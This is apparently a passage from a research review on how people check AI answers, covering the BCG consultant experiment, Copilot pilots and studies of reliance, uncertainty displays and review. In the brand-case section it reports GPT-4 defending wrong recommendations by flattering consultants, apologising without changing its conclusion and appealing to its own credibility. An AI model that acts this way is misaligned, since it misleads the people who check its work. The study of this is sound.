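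We can use the worked example to estimate how much this would matter for deciding what to check. Users in that example caught 1.35 errors per hour when checking easy answers and 0.36 when checking hard ones. If rarity halved the chance of spotting an error in an easy answer, from 90% to 45%, they would catch about 0.68 per hour, still nearly twice as many as among the hard answers. Checking hard answers would catch more errors only if that chance fell below 24%.

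## What happens at work when a task is beyond the model?

The participants who judged sums and anagrams saw one answer at a time and had to give a verdict on each. At work, an AI's answer is more often part of something longer, such as a memo, and the writer decides how far to rely on it. The best-known test of what happens when the AI is wrong took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and later in the journal *Organization Science*.

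The capability frontier is the boundary between tasks on which AI help improves a person's work and tasks on which it worsens it. It is called jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it. Its position depends on how useful a model's help is, which isn't the same as how well the model does alone. In *CentaurBench* (2026), Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues ranked models both as assistants and working alone. On five of seven tasks, the model that did best alone was not the best assistant.

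### The brand case

The 758 consultants who took part made up about 7% of BCG's consulting staff below management level, and most were early in their careers. Of these, 385 developed a new shoe in up to 18 steps, from first ideas to a press release, and the other 373 advised a fictional clothing company. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write prompts for it.

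On the shoe task, consultants with GPT-4 completed on average 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster than consultants without it, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher.

The clothing company had three brands, for men, women and children, and its chief executive wanted to know which one to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data for each brand and notes from interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words that recommended a brand and suggested ways to improve it. Details in the interviews changed what the figures meant, and therefore which brand was the right choice, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. The designers had adapted the case from BCG's job interviews and tested it repeatedly to make sure that GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, even when it had both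 the interviews and the data.

The researchers also tried to make the two sets of tasks about equally complex. If they succeeded, a consultant who decided what to check by how hard the work seemed would have had no warning that GPT-4 was reliable for the shoe tasks and unreliable for the brand tasks. But the published results include no difficulty ratings from the consultants, and each consultant worked on only one set, so none of them had to tell the two apart.

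The note to the chief executive, though, combined a task beyond the model, choosing the brand, with one within its abilities, writing persuasively. The same consultant could therefore get good help with the writing and bad help with the choice.

### Worse answers, better written

The three groups did as follows on the brand case:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
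| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time, in seconds | 2,260 | 1,853 | 1,571 |
| Average time, in minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Rated coherence of the note (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Taken together, about 65% of the consultants with GPT-4 chose the right brand, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. The abstract gives this difference of roughly 19 percentage points as "19%", but the relative fall is about 23%. The share of wrong recommendations more than doubled, from 15.5% to 35%.

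The 23% is also a minimum estimate of the harm. If GPT-4 helped nobody who would have missed the right brand alone, then nearly a quarter of the consultants who would have succeeded without it failed with it. If it did help some, the share who failed because of it must be higher.

The brand case was easy for these consultants if difficulty is measured by how many people fail, since more than four in five solved it unaided. It would not be easy for the general public. Still, GPT-4 failed at something most people in the job could do, just as older models failed on easy anagrams.

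Dell'Acqua and colleagues also estimated the effects with regressions, which allow for chance differences between the groups. Having GPT-4 lowered the chance of a right answer by 13.9 percentage points, and having both GPT-4 and the overview lowered it by 24.5. Their standard errors imply ranges of about 4 to 24 points and 14 to 35 points. The effects barely changed when the researchers controlled for factors including consultants' results on the baseline task, gender, office location, and time at the firm. Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to choose the right brand than the others, a difference similar in size to the effect of having GPT-4 without the overview.

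The evidence that the overview made things worse is weaker. Even if the overview had no effect, a difference this large between the two AI groups would arise by chance in almost one experiment in ten. In the shoe task, the overview slightly improved answer quality.

The researchers also controlled for how familiar consultants were with language models and how often they used ChatGPT, and again the effects hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that the AI groups did worse because their members had different prior experience with these tools. It doesn't show whether experienced users were better protected, which would require comparing GPT-4's effect on experienced and inexperienced users.

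Anyone reviewing the notes would have found little sign of the problem in the writing. Graders who had not been told the right brand rated how clear, coherent and persuasive each note was, and GPT-4 raised the ratings of notes that recommended a wrong brand as well as those that recommended the right one. Consultants without AI averaged 5.95 when they chose the right brand and 5.33 when they chose a wrong one. In the regressions, GPT-4 raised the rating of a wrong note by between 1.4 and 1.8 points, to around 7. A wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 therefore tended to be rated higher than a right one written without it. The estimate for wrong notes is imprecise, because only about 20 consultants without AI chose a wrong brand.

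### Did the consultants fail to check?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the fall to overreliance. They suggest that consultants didn't know whether the task was within the AI's abilities and were "falling asleep at the wheel". The phrase comes from an earlier experiment in which recruiters with a very good AI became careless and made worse decisions than recruiters with a poorer one. Dell'Acqua told Somers, in *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers' productivity*, that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

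The times fit this explanation. Consultants with GPT-4 finished about 7 minutes sooner than those without AI. Those who also had the overview finished about 11 minutes sooner and were the least accurate group. They used 26 of their 60 minutes on average, so most of them could have gone back to the interviews. They had reason to, because the bottom 5% of performers lost a commendation that counted towards their annual bonus, and BCG doesn't reward its consultants for finishing early.

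But GPT-4 can draft a note in moments, so a consultant who checked as carefully as ever would also have finished sooner. On the shoe task, where quality rose, consultants with GPT-4 reached the last step 28% faster than those without AI, and those who also had the overview reached it 22% faster. On the brand case, the savings were 18% and 30%. Savings this large can therefore occur without any loss of quality, and the published experiment did not measure checking directly.

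The chat logs provide better evidence. BCG's platform recorded every prompt and reply, and several of the same researchers later studied how the 244 consultants with GPT-4 had worked on the brand case. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) describe three groups in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*. About 27% of the consultants, the "self-automators", gave GPT-4 the whole job and accepted the result with few or no changes. Another 60%, the "cyborgs", used it at every stage but argued with it, pointed out contradictions and asked it to check its work. The remaining 14%, the "centaurs", did the analysis themselves and asked for help only with particular parts. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

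The self-automators are the consultants who best fit the image of people no longer thinking for themselves. According to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 44% of them handed in GPT-4's output unchanged. That is about 29 people, or 12% of everyone who had GPT-4.

The 29 who did no more than paste are probably too few to explain the whole effect. Of the 244 consultants, 85 recommended a wrong brand. At the error rate of the group without AI, only about 38 would have, so GPT-4 seems to have added about 47 errors. Even if all 29 had been misled, 18 of the added errors would have come from people who did more than paste. This calculation is only suggestive, because chance alone could put the true number of added errors anywhere from about 26 to 68.

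Many consultants did try to check GPT-4's output. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh reports on an analysis of 72 who did so by questioning it in the chat. GPT-4 usually defended its recommendation. It first gave more supporting figures, then apologised and flattered the consultant without changing its conclusion, and finally also appealed to its own credibility and to their partnership. Candelon and colleagues also report that when cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its own work, its confident defence of a wrong answer sometimes convinced them.

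If those 72 were the only consultants who questioned GPT-4 in this way, they made up about 30% of those who had access to it. The share who checked its answer could be well above 30%, because others may have compared it with the interview notes on their own, which chat logs would not record.

In the rule for when a check is worthwhile, these consultants had a problem with d, the chance that a check finds an existing error. They checked by questioning GPT-4, which had made the mistake, and it produced more arguments for the same conclusion. Rereading the interviews could have exposed the error, because they contained the details GPT-4 had misjudged. So apparently some consultants checked too little and others checked in the wrong place, and a simple count of who checked would include the second group among the careful ones.

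There is little evidence on how well the second group did. Walsh doesn't say how many of the 72 ended up with a wrong brand, or whether they did worse than consultants who asked nothing. Perhaps questioning GPT-4 helped a little, but less than it should have.

Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes one who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. A consultant who works like this never has to decide whether to check GPT-4's recommendation, because she doesn't ask for one. However, the consultants chose how they worked, and those surest of their analysis may have been more likely both to do it themselves and to get it right. The centaurs' success therefore doesn't show that the self-automators would have done as well by copying them.

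Consultants may also have trusted GPT-4 because their employer had given it to them for the task. Across both sets of tasks, 97.6% of them used it at least once, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues say its use was strongly encouraged. An employee who finds a tool on her own might trust it less.

### What one chosen task can show

The experiment used only one task outside the frontier, and the designers chose it because GPT-4 failed at it. They had some trouble finding a task on which consultants would reliably beat the model. The 19-point fall therefore measures how much having GPT-4 hurt consultants on that task, not how often such tasks come up in their everyday work.

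Without knowing how often assignments fall outside the frontier, a firm can't weigh the losses against the gains. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI saves half an hour on an average assignment and that a wrong recommendation wastes 100 hours. If AI lowers accuracy by 19 points on assignments outside the frontier and leaves it unchanged on the rest, the time saved outweighs the errors as long as fewer than about one assignment in 38 lies outside. If errors were quick to fix, the firm could tolerate far more of them. The same uncertainty applies to an individual consultant, who may have been right to trust GPT-4 on most of her tasks and unlucky to get this one.

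Developers have also replaced GPT-4 with much stronger models. The consultants used the version available at the end of April 2023, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new release can move a given task inside the frontier. Some current models might solve the brand case. The results are therefore out of date as a measure of what AI can do in consulting, but they are still evidence that people can do worse with a fluent assistant that is wrong than with no assistant, even on a task within their competence.

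### Mixed results in other workplaces

Later studies have found the same mixture of gains and losses in office work. In the autumn of 2024, the UK's Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Excel, and it published its evaluation, *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot*, in August 2025. According to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, staff with Copilot wrote emails and report summaries faster and better than staff without it, although they saved little time on emails. The technology site Fudzilla reports that Copilot made data analysis in Excel slower and less accurate. Staff made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting by hand.

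These results are weaker evidence than the BCG experiment. Most of the participants were volunteers, and only 30% were selected at random. The Department for Business and Trade itself says the evaluation lacked a counterfactual, so there is no reliable way to tell how the same staff would have done without Copilot.

The losses also differed in how easy they were to notice. BCG's consultants saved time while their accuracy fell, so the work seemed to be going well. The civil servants who used Copilot in Excel were both slower and less accurate, and people who find that a tool slows them down have a reason to stop using it even if they miss the errors. Staff used Copilot most in Word, Teams and Outlook and only occasionally in Excel and PowerPoint. They may have learned where it was weak, or their jobs may simply involve more email than spreadsheets.

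Civil Service World's *Copilot* reports that participants in the pilot noticed some false statements in Copilot's output. But the department collected its evidence mainly through diaries, and people can only write down the errors they notice, so the pilot can't show what share they missed.

### Could workers tell which tasks were which?

In the BCG experiment, the main evidence that consultants couldn't tell the task was beyond GPT-4 is that those who had it were less accurate than the group without AI. They were free to ignore it, and if they had known it would get the brand wrong, they could have worked as the other group did and been right about 84% of the time.

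Workers can often describe a tool's weaknesses in general terms. In a separate trial of Copilot across the British government, covered in IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*, a participant who worked on policy said it was good at extracting themes from documents but struggled with "nuanced or context-heavy data requiring human judgement". That description would fit the brand case, since the interviews supplied the context for the figures. But a consultant who agreed with it could still have been misled, because the spreadsheet seemed to need no context.

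*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compares randomized trials and finds that the ambiguity of a task matters more than its complexity. People gain most consistently from AI on structured tasks, while results on ambiguous ones vary with how they use it. Someone deciding what to check might therefore do better to ask how much room a task leaves for interpretation than how hard it is.

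People have some ability to tell good suggestions from bad. In a non-workplace experiment described in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two leading answers to each question. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Their ability to tell the difference was much closer to none, which would have made the two rates equal, than to perfect, which would have made the second rate zero.

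Yet participants' accuracy did not fall on the questions the model got wrong. It was 5.3 points higher than without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This may be because they would have failed most of those questions anyway: participants who rejected a wrong suggestion were still right only 28.9% of the time. The consultants, by contrast, had an 84.5% chance of choosing the right brand without help. Accepting wrong answers lowers a person's accuracy most on tasks she could have done herself, which is a reason to worry about errors on tasks that are easy for humans in particular.

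Knowledge of the subject seems to help people judge AI output. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals who thought aloud while working on a realistic data analysis with an AI agent. Experts broke the plan into parts, steered the agent and questioned its output, whereas novices pasted the output in and accepted it. Expertise made more difference to whether the finished work was valid and whether the worker could defend it than to whether it looked complete. A study of 20 people can illustrate these habits but can't show how common they are. Both this study and the BCG experiment indicate that looking complete is little evidence that work is correct.

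Workers might also learn which tasks are beyond a model by seeing it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how 577 people reacted to errors in AI-generated diagrams. The AI failed on 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams, which were either easy or hard. People used it less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce its use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux, by contrast, found that failures on easy mathematics problems lowered people's estimates more than failures on hard ones.

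People who use a model less often because it has failed may still not know which tasks to keep from it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that high average accuracy doesn't make a model easy to use well if people can't tell how reliable it is on the task at hand. A consultant who gave up GPT-4 after seeing it choose the wrong brand would avoid the next such error but also lose its help with the shoe.

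## What helps people put their checking where the errors are?

A remedy for poorly targeted checking has to change which answers people check, rather than just make them trust the model less. Under the rule for when a check is worthwhile, a remedy could give people a more accurate estimate of p (the chance that an answer is wrong), raise d (the chance that a check finds the error) or lower c (the time and effort a check takes). Some remedies only require more effort from people, and others change the model.

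### Teaching people where a model fails

The most direct way to correct a user's estimate of p is to tell her what the model gets wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines why this has worked less well than one might hope. In the method studied, a program looks for patterns in a model's wrong answers on a test and describes them in words. Users then learn these descriptions as guidelines, such as not to use the model for linear equations in one variable.

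When Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023, it made people more accurate at classifying pictures with the help of an image-recognition program. It did not help people who used GPT-3.5 to answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

One possible reason is that GPT-3.5's errors were too scattered to teach. To find out, Stringham and colleagues sorted test questions by subject or skill and calculated two quantities for each group:

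coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

Teaching users a pattern with high coverage alerts them to many errors, and if its error ratio is also high, they won't learn to distrust too many correct answers. The researchers counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one question in three wrong. All five mathematics subjects in MMLU qualified.

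The outlook is worse for users of better models. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems covering 49 skills, five skills qualified for GPT-3.5 and contained 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, only one skill qualified, with 11.2% of the errors. A user who learned that pattern perfectly would have no warning of nearly nine errors in ten. (The researchers set aside one skill with an accuracy of zero as an outlier, although a user would surely want to hear about it.)

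The descriptions may also have been poor. The 2023 method never scored above 3.25 on a 1-to-5 scale of how well its descriptions matched the known patterns, and descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important. Simply showing GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases.

The 2023 experiment measured the combined accuracy of the person and the model, which can stay the same even when the person has learned to spot the model's errors. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right. After a lesson, a user rejects 30 of its 40 wrong answers and 10 of its 60 right ones. If she can only guess on those 40 questions, she gets about 10 right. With the 50 right answers she accepted, the total is about 60, the same as the model alone. If she could look things up and get 80% of the 40 right, the total would be 82.

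Stringham and colleagues measured whether people can anticipate the model's errors. They asked 20 participants whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the 2023 descriptions, and then asked about the same questions again. Eighteen participants improved, and the average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations.

There was no comparison group without a lesson, so part of that gain may come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whom the researchers recruited after crowdworkers in a pilot gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. The researchers didn't measure joint accuracy, so the contrast with the 2023 result is between two experiments with different people. But if the gain is real, poor descriptions can't fully explain the earlier failure, since the same descriptions produced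 the gain.

People can also misapply a lesson. Participants got better at anticipating errors on elementary mathematics, where their success rose from 60% to 92%, but worse on questions about moral scenarios, where it fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they matched these questions to descriptions that didn't fit. Lessons also go out of date. A warning about elementary mathematics suited GPT-3.5 but would waste the time of someone using the recent models that added short sums without a mistake.

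The participants said only whether they would use the AI. In practice, a user who expects an error can still use the AI and check its answer. A better estimate of p then helps her only if d is high enough, so a lesson about the AI's failures works best for someone who also has a textbook to check against.

### Displaying the model's uncertainty

A display beside each answer could update the user's estimate of p without a lesson. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared three such displays with no display. Its 192 participants, who had no medical training, each judged eight of GPT-4o mini's answers to difficult medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

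One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. In a third group, red shading marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The main results were:

| | No display | One score | Diagram with scores | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
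| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Judged correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly increased link clicks or searches, and the diagram reduced both. Participants who saw the diagram clicked links on about 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for those without a display. The paper gives much lower click rates for the diagram group in another analysis, so the direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The researchers suggest that participants used the diagram instead of an outside check. One participant skipped the checks because the AI tool seemed to summarise "all key information".

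Yet the diagram may have helped people check where the errors were. Participants who saw it searched the web for 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, while those without a display showed no significant difference. They also accepted wrong answers no more often than the people who checked more. Perhaps most of the checks they skipped would have found nothing. If so, they saved time with little loss of accuracy, though the experiment can't show which checks they would otherwise have made.

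The shaded words are more worrying because they raised agreement with the AI by about six percentage points, about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Some participants used the shading to decide what to look up, while others found it distracting.

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, probably in part because the questions were so hard that checking often didn't reveal the error. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but judged only half the answers correctly, no better than chance. The displays also showed the model's own estimates, which are often overconfident. Because every question was difficult, the experiment doesn't show whether a sign of doubt would make people check the answer to a question that looks easy.

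### The model's own difficulty ratings

A user could also ask the model how hard a question is and check the answers to the ones it rates as hard. *Wrong and More Confident* provides data on this from 38 models and 60 graduate economics problems. Each model rated the problems from 1 to 10 without solving them, and answered them separately. The error rates, with the problems grouped by rating, were:

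| Model's difficulty rating | 1.0–4.0 | 4.2–6.5 | 6.6–7.5 | 7.6–9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, original problem | 33.4% | 32.3% | 40.6% | 61.9% |
| Wrong answers, irrelevant passage added | 51.0% | 46.6% | 50.9% | 68.0% |

The ratings contain some information. On the original problems, an answer in the top group was nearly twice as likely to be wrong as one in the bottom group, so if all checks took equally long, it would make sense to start with the top group. But that group contained only about 27% of the errors, and below 6.5 the ratings hardly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

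With an irrelevant passage added, models did as badly on the problems they had rated easiest as on those they had rated fairly hard. The passage raised the error rate by 17.6 percentage points on the problems rated easiest and by 6.1 on those rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because a model can't get worse at a problem it never solves, and such cases were three times as common among the problems rated hardest. When the analysis excludes problems that a model solved less than 20% of the time, the increase in errors no longer shrinks significantly as rated difficulty rises.

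The paper adds that human reviewers are least likely to check the problems a model rates as easy. That may be true, but the study didn't involve any reviewers. The models rated the problems about 0.2 points easier with the passage than without it. Chance could explain so small a difference, but either way the ratings didn't indicate the extra errors.

### Checking a random sample

Lessons, displays and ratings all give the user somebody else's estimate of p. She could instead estimate it herself by checking a random sample of the answers she would normally skip. This would give her an error rate for the kinds of question she asks, which published tests can't provide. It would also let her see errors in easy answers that might persuade her to check them more often, and that she would miss if she never checked them.

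The sample has to be random because the answers that catch the user's eye may be wrong more often than the rest. Suppose the user in the worked example gets 80 easy-looking answers a week and checks eight of them at random, which takes 16 minutes. If 5% are wrong and she catches 90% of the errors in the answers she checks, she has about a 31% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and an 89% chance by the end of the sixth. It would take longer to justify not checking, because she would need about 225 correct answers in a row, or 28 weeks of sampling.

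By sampling eight easy answers, she catches 0.36 errors a week if 5% of them are wrong and 0.07 if 1% are. If she spent the same 16 minutes on hard-looking answers, she would catch about 0.10. So even if the easy answers contain no errors, sampling them means she misses only about one more error every ten weeks.

But a sample measures only the errors her checks can find, and a quick glance would still miss a metal left off a list. She should therefore check the sampled answers more thoroughly than usual.

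Nobody seems to have tested random sampling as a habit for people who use language models. The closest evidence comes from Lijo's AI reviewer, which checked far more once it had the true error rate. People might respond less predictably, since someone who finds one error in forty answers may conclude either that the model is hopeless or that the error was a fluke.

### Making each check cheaper or more effective

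If checks took less time, users could check more of the answers that look safe. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of shortening a check with 162 people, who judged facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles about threatened animals. The facts ranged from where a study took place to what it recommended, and about 30% of them were wrong.

A third of the participants checked each answer against the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer. The rest saw an explanation written by a language model. The first three rows of this table are the reported results, and the others follow from them by arithmetic:

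| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Errors caught per minute | about 0.29 | about 0.44 | about 0.29 |

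The paragraphs made checks faster without a significant loss of accuracy. The explanations made them faster still, but people missed more than twice as many errors as with the full article. Per minute, they caught no more errors than people who worked through the article. (The times cover only the answers that people judged correctly, so the last row is rough.)

This barely shows in overall accuracy. The three groups' accuracy didn't differ by a statistically significant amount, because most answers were right and people who saw explanations accepted nearly all of those. Overall accuracy could be even more misleading if errors were rarer. If 5% of the answers were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, those with explanations would judge about 95% of answers correctly despite missing 60% of the errors, while those with the full article would judge about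 90% correctly.

The explanations were one-sided, which limits what the experiment shows. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they had instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes said a wrong answer was wrong anyway. An AI instructed to look for errors might have helped more. Still, the consultants had a similar experience when they asked GPT-4 about its own recommendation and received more arguments for it.

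The harm from explanations appeared mainly in complex answers, such as lists of threats to an animal or summaries of findings, where people were more accurate with the full article than with an explanation. Accuracy with only the relevant paragraphs fell in between, though the gap between the paragraphs and the full article may be due to chance. For short facts such as a location, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy. So someone who wants to check more easy-looking answers can probably save time by reading a few relevant paragraphs, and keep the full document for answers that draw on several parts of it.

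Making answers easier to check might also lead people to check more often, but this experiment couldn't show that. Participants had to judge every answer, and the researchers excluded articles for which people had hardly opened the supporting material.

### Asking for more effort

Designers can also add a step that makes people stop and think before accepting an answer. If users must complete the step before going on, designers call it a cognitive forcing function. In an earlier experiment that Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) cite, forcing people to think about an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but the most effective versions annoyed people.

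Ghosh and colleagues tried this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans for writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

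People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who considered what might go wrong accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise. The experiment therefore supports choosing the first exercise over the second, but doesn't show that either is better than no exercise. Participants rated the less effective exercise as more helpful.

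The paper's own regression conflicts even with that result. After allowing for differences between people and tasks, it estimates that the odds of accurate feedback were about 0.45 times as high when people searched for assumptions as when they did no exercise. It also estimates that people were more accurate on the faulty plans, whereas the raw results show the opposite. Coding the outcome backwards would explain both reversals, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

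A gentler approach is to add short critiques to the AI's suggestions and let people ignore them. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) call these "provocations" in *It makes you think*. They asked 24 people to shortlist charities for a grant or films for a family evening, using criteria suggested by an AI. Half the participants saw a critique beside each criterion, such as a warning that a more detailed grant proposal doesn't guarantee success.

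People who saw critiques produced more varied shortlists, but neither this difference nor those in measured reflection and trust were statistically significant. The evidence that the critiques prompted critical thinking comes from interviews and what participants said while they worked. Since no shortlist was correct or incorrect, the study couldn't test whether critiques help people catch errors. Participants' reactions depended partly on how urgent and important the task was, and on whether they could act on the critique.

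Both experiments applied the same treatment to good and bad output. Ghosh and colleagues gave the exercises on every task, and Drosos and colleagues attached a critique to every initial suggestion. Such prompts can add effort, but they direct it towards errors only if people respond more strongly when the output is wrong. In the writing experiment, participants changed their verdicts somewhat more often on faulty plans, but this difference could be due to chance.

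The extra effort also takes time. Suppose a prompt adds one minute to each of 100 answers, 5% of which are wrong, and raises the chance of catching an error from 50% to 70%. It then catches one more error for every 100 minutes spent, which is worthwhile only if a missed error would waste more than 100 minutes. If the designer could show the prompt only on a group of 20 answers that contained four of the five errors, it would catch 0.8 more errors in 20 minutes, or one for every 25 minutes. The checkpoints for AI agents follow this principle, as they were placed using a model of where they would save the most time. But the designer needs to know which answers are risky, and a prompt that appears only when a question looks hard would repeat the user's mistake of judging risk by apparent difficulty.

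### Changing the model

Developers could also make a model's errors easier to predict. The plainer presentation that reduced over-adoption in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment changes what people expect of a system, but not which questions it gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues proposed using people's expectations of difficulty in training to increase difficulty concordance, and teaching models to decline questions they are likely to get wrong.

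The two invented models from the discussion of concordance show what the first proposal could achieve. The first model gets gradually worse as questions get harder, while the second fails only at the two hardest levels. Suppose a user asks each model 100 questions at each of the five levels and checks only the answers at the two hardest. Checking by difficulty this way would cover all 200 of the second model's errors, but only 125 of the first model's 200.

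Zhou and colleagues didn't train such a model, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether people check better when they use one. Concordance would also have to hold for difficulty as the user perceives it, which varies from person to person. Even then, errors would be most common on the questions whose answers users may be least able to judge.

Declining to answer would help there, because a refusal needs no checking, but only if the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. A crude rule based on the economics ratings would have helped only a little. If the models had declined every problem that they rated above 7.5, they would have withheld about 17% of their answers to the original problems, and 38% of those withheld answers were correct. The error rate would have fallen from 40% for all answers to about 35% for the remaining ones.

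## How far can human review be relied on as a safeguard?

Firms that have staff review AI answers hope the reviewers will reject wrong answers and keep right ones. A single accuracy figure may not show a failure at either task, so some researchers measure the two abilities separately.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have each participant answer a question alone, look at the AI's answer, and then answer again. From the results they calculate two rates:

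relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

They leave out questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment in those cases.

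Suppose a trainee accountant sorts 100 expenses into categories, first alone and then with an AI's suggestions. The numbers are invented:

| | Expenses | Right at first | Right after the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, trainee right | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| AI right, trainee wrong | 35 | 0 | 28 |
| AI wrong, trainee right | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| AI wrong, trainee wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 76 |

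With the AI's help, her accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, and her relative AI reliance is 80% (28 of 35). But she is a poor safeguard against the AI's mistakes. Her relative self-reliance is only 20% (3 of 15), and on the 20 expenses that the AI got wrong, she makes 17 errors, compared with 5 when she worked alone. If she had accepted every suggestion, 80 of the 100 would have been right.

The two rates also show whether she can tell good advice from bad. When she and the AI disagree, she keeps her own answer one time in five, both when she is right (3 of 15) and when she is wrong (7 of 35). She would do as well by keeping one in five of her answers at random. The two rates add up to 100% whenever a person keeps right and wrong answers equally often, so only a total above 100% is a sign that the person can tell good advice from bad.

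By this test, participants in the researchers' own experiment showed very little ability to tell right advice from wrong. The 199 participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of them. Those who saw only the AI's verdict kept 71.9% of their right answers when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance) and corrected 29.6% of their wrong answers when the AI was right (relative AI reliance). Schemmer and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants also kept the other 70.4% of their wrong answers, so they seem mostly to have stuck with their first answer. Other participants also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI. They did slightly better, keeping 69.5% of their right answers and 61.1% of their wrong ones.

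Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when a person with AI advice is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. The trainee doesn't meet this standard, because 76% is less than the AI's 80%. Neither group in the experiment met it either, because advice did not significantly improve on people's unaided accuracy of about 55%.

These rates have limits as measures of a safeguard. Users normally see the AI's answer before they form their own, so there is no first answer to compare it with. Relative self-reliance also counts only questions that the person could already answer, so it can't show whether a reviewer spots errors in work she couldn't have done herself. The share of all wrong AI answers that she rejects is a more useful measure of that. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists the two rates as one of three main approaches to measuring reliance and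 finds little research on whether any of them is valid across fields.

### Is relying on human oversight a hazard?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that "relying on human oversight for these systems is a hazard", especially where the truth is critical. They say this applies until developers change how they train models. They base the warning on their finding that participants often accepted wrong answers and didn't reject more of them as errors became more common.

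One reply is that review can be worthwhile even if it misses some errors. If a model gets 5% of answers wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, only 2% of the answers are wrong after review. That is a large gain if the review takes little time and effort.

Relying on human review is dangerous when people overestimate how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose a clinic uses a model without review only for tasks on which it errs 1% of the time. The clinic then introduces review, assumes that its staff will catch 95% of errors, and gives the model tasks on which it errs 10% of the time. It expects errors in 0.5% of the results. If the staff catch only 60% of errors, the actual rate is 4%, four times what the clinic accepted without review. Review reduces the errors in a given set of answers, but overestimating it can increase errors overall by leading people to use the model for tasks on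 which it errs more often. Zhou and colleagues' warning is most convincing when read as a warning about this kind of reliance.

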